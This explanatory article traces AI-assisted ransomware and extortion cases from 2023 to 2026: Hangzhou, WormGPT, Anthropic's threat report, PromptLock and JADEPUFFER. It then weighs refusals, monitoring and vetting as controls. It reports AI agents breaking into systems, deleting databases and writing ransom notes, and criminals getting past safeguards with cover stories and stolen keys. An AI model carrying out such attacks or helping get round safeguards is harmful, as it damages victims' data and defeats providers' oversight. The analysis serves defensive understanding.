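The Hangzhou case was a first only for ransomware, as Chinese police had linked ChatGPT to crime for most of a year before the arrests. In February 2023, Beijing police issued a warning about the chatbot that mentioned both crimes and rumours, which the South China Morning Post recalled in its article on Hangzhou. In May, police in the north-western province of Gansu detained a man surnamed Hong, whom they accused of using ChatGPT to write a false story that a train crash had killed nine construction workers. According to *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023), 21 accounts owned by one media company spread the story, which had 15,000 views by the time officials realised it was false. The case was one of the first under Chinese rules on deepfakes that had taken effect that January. The South China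 Morning Post's *ChatGPT* called Hong's detention the first known time that police had held someone over use of the chatbot.

That summer, criminals were also advertising their own chatbots. WormGPT went on sale in June for 100 euros a month on Hack Forums, a website popular with hackers. Its developer promised answers without ChatGPT's restrictions and claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an older model that anyone could download. The developer closed the service on 8 August, blaming the publicity.

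FraudGPT and several similar services appeared in July, but they may not have been separate models. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* (2023), a study of criminal forums, found only advertisements and demonstration videos for FraudGPT. The researchers thought such services probably used stolen accounts to pass customers' questions on to ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which would mean that buyers were paying extra for publicly available chatbots.

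### How the press used the case

Other outlets repeated the South China Morning Post's claim that the case was the first of its kind in China, and some gave ChatGPT a larger role. The Indian news agency IANS's headline, *4 held in China for using ChatGPT to execute ransomware attack*, suggests that the chatbot helped carry out the attack, although the article's opening sentence mentions only that it was used to develop the ransomware.

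Hackread, a cybersecurity news site, treated the arrests as confirmation of what it already believed. It wrote that the arrests "should not come as a surprise" because criminals had been eager to exploit ChatGPT, and those who could not had built WormGPT and FraudGPT. The article does not mention the doubts about FraudGPT, and the confession included too little about ChatGPT to support such a broad conclusion.

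### Two readings of the threat

Many people feared that chatbots would create new offenders by letting unskilled people commit serious cybercrime. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures* that AI keeps lowering the technical threshold, so that people without an advanced technical background can take part in complex crimes. Their examples include using ChatGPT to write malicious code and scripts for scams. All of them work for the Beijing police, and Gao is a deputy director of the force.

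Others thought that chatbots mostly saved time for people who already had the skills, which should let the same offenders get more done. Trend Micro found that malware developers often asked ChatGPT for a particular function and then built the code into their own programs. Its researchers concluded that criminals used ChatGPT much as other programmers did, and that they saw little reason to develop their own models because it already met their needs.

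The same Trend Micro study also states, however, that AI had drastically lowered the barrier to entry and that someone who could not code could now make malware. Its support for this was mainly a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that English was the hottest new programming language. Its evidence for the time savings was forum posts in which developers described how they worked. Such posts are imperfect evidence too, because sellers boast and beginners have less to show, but they at least describe actual use.

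Both readings can be true because they concern different people. The disagreement is about which group does more additional harm. The Hangzhou suspects were trained security professionals, so they fit the second reading. Ryuki Hayashi, who had no IT training and was convicted in Tokyo, fits the first better, though he seems never to have attacked anyone. Neither case shows how common others like it are.

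### Who cited the case afterwards

Gao and colleagues surveyed AI crime in China and abroad in a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* but did not mention the Hangzhou case, although the arrests had taken place more than a year earlier. Their only ransomware example is an "AI-driven" attack that supposedly paralysed Tokyo's subway and traffic lights in May 2023. They give no source for it, and the example is doubtful because an attack that stopped the Tokyo subway would have been world news.

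One estimate of how widely AI crime could spread found that offenders might use AI in 214 of the 1,071 main types of case that Chinese police handle, or about 20%. This shows where AI might be useful to criminals, but not how often they have used it. A domestic case with a reported confession would have been better evidence on that point.

The Ministry of Public Security's January 2025 list of model cases probably includes the Hangzhou group but does not mention AI. In September 2026, the ransomware page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, listed two incidents, both from 2026. The Hangzhou case was not one of them, though the database may file it under another heading. The case therefore seems to have had little influence on official reports and research. Researchers had no malware sample, chat log or published judgment to study.

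### What Anthropic found in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes criminals who had used its chatbot Claude. The company could examine activity on its own service, so it had much better evidence about the AI's part than the public has for Hangzhou. It published only simulated examples, not the original conversations, so outsiders must take its account largely on trust.

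In the largest case, one criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, to steal data and extort money from organisations that included hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. Anthropic said at least 17 organisations were potentially affected in a single month. The AI searched for weak systems, helped break into them, sorted the stolen data, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied the goal, the working instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. The ransom demands ranged from 75,000 to 500,000 dollars in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it, so this was not ransomware in the strict sense.

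Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one sophisticated person could now do what might previously have required a team of them, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. If Klein is right, one of the four Hangzhou suspects might have carried out the attack alone by 2025.

A British case in the same report supports the first reading. Since at least January 2025, a seller had offered ransomware on criminal forums for between 400 and 1,200 dollars. Claude wrote the difficult parts, including the encryption, while the seller directed the work, packaged the product and advertised it. According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able to write or repair such code without AI. The case shows that an apparently unskilled person could produce ransomware for sale. The report gives no sales figures and identifies no victims, so it does not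 establish how much damage the ransomware did.

The developer most like the Hangzhou suspects was a Russian speaker who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic could trace this because it could compare its own records with public samples.

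### PromptLock, a laboratory prototype

Researchers at New York University went further in August 2025 and built ransomware that needed no human operator once it was running. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the program, which contains written instructions instead of finished malicious code. It sends these instructions to a language model, which examines the computer, picks out valuable files, writes the attack code and composes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own data. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* confirms that this prototype is the program also known as PromptLock.

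The people involved designed the program, wrote the instructions and tested it on simulated victims beforehand. They also assumed that the attacker was already inside the victim's computer, and left out negotiation and payment. The experiment therefore shows that openly downloadable models could handle the middle of an attack in 2025. Raz and colleagues expect such tools to help individuals with no experience writing malware. That is plausible, but experts built this one, and no beginner took part in the test.

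### JADEPUFFER and the human behind it

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented ransomware attack driven from start to finish by an AI agent. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gave the unknown operator that name. The agent entered a poorly protected server, searched it for passwords and then attacked a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. When a login failed, it found the cause and sent a working correction 31 seconds later, which Clark considered too fast for a human.

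The phrase "from start to finish" omits the human preparation for the attack. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database that it had not found during the attack, which suggests that someone had obtained it earlier. Yet the AI-written incident summary in the OECD's *JADEPUFFER* states that the agent acted "without human intervention". As in the Hangzhou case, a short retelling attributed more to the AI than the investigators had.

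The operator's skill is disputed. Clark wrote that the skill needed to run ransomware had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". Aaron Walton of the security company Expel instead pointed to the mistakes. He notes in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, that nobody had saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. He also thought the Bitcoin address in the note was not the operator's. Clark was less sure. A language model could have reproduced the address from memory, since it is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet.

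If Walton is right, JADEPUFFER is strong evidence for part of the first reading, because an amateur with an AI agent could destroy a company's data but did not know how to run a profitable extortion. However, both men were inferring skill from behaviour, and an experienced criminal who let an agent work unchecked could produce the same mistakes. Most of what is known about the attack also comes from a single source, Sysdig, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)*.

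In the other case in the AI Incident Database, a Russian-speaking operator linked to the Aurora ransomware group reportedly used an AI coding agent running a Claude model against several organisations in April and May 2026. Some of the agent's tasks succeeded and others failed. Independent reporting identified six affected companies but could not establish how much the AI had contributed to each break-in. ChatGPT's contribution to the Hangzhou attack is similarly unclear.

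The second reading described 2023 better, because the models needed a competent person to check their work. By 2026 the first had become much more credible, because agents could carry out and correct long sequences of steps themselves. Skilled criminals have also gained, and the known cases are too few to say whether skilled or unskilled criminals have gained more.

### Refusals, monitoring, bans or vetting

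The Hangzhou case illustrates a problem with relying on chatbots to refuse criminal requests. A model can decline to write ransomware, but someone who asks it to speed up encryption code may be working on backup software. Refusing all such requests would obstruct many honest programmers, and the criminal in Anthropic's largest case had a cover story ready to make the requests seem legitimate.

Monitoring lets a provider look at a pattern of requests instead of judging each one alone. Anthropic banned the accounts in its 2025 cases, developed new detection methods and shared technical clues with other organisations. But it banned the data thief only after the attacks had begun. It acted sooner in another case, when its automated systems closed two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created. The group abandoned the other two without sending a request, but went on to develop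 new malware and compromise more than 140 victims without Claude.

Stolen accounts make bans even less effective. The JADEPUFFER agent searched its first server for keys to several companies' AI services, and Clark warned that attackers who run agents on stolen keys pay almost nothing. The provider may then see only unusual activity on a legitimate customer's account.

Companies can vet users before giving them access to a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, released in November 2026. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI also gave only vetted researchers and partners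 unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity.

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate systems that screen requests. When they block a high-risk task such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, an older Claude model answers instead. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the new version blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic considered the protection equally strong. The figure suggests less inconvenience for honest users but does not show how many harmful requests got through. Earlier that year, a way around the safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. Anthropic's new classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and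 Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Vetting would probably have kept the Hangzhou group from using Mythos, unless its members were backed by a respectable company. Vetting is less effective against a dishonest employee of an approved organisation. The three Americans sentenced for the BlackCat attacks of 2023 all worked in cybersecurity.

More fundamentally, none of these controls applies to a model that people can download and run themselves. Raz and colleagues chose such models for PromptLock partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account. They argued that anyone with ordinary hardware could repeat the attack without depending on a provider. WormGPT was already using such a model before the Hangzhou attack, if its developer told the truth when he said it was built on GPT-J.

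Supporters of controls can reply that criminals keep using commercial models although free ones exist. The data thief, the British seller and the Aurora operator all used Claude, presumably because it was better or more convenient, and that gave Anthropic a chance to detect them. Supporters can also argue that restricting the strongest models gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But the extra time helps only defenders who use it, and the JADEPUFFER agent exploited, among other things, a weakness that had been public since 2021.

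These replies are convincing for the most capable models, which can find previously unknown flaws. They do not apply to the kind of help that the Hangzhou suspects reportedly received, which downloadable models can now give.
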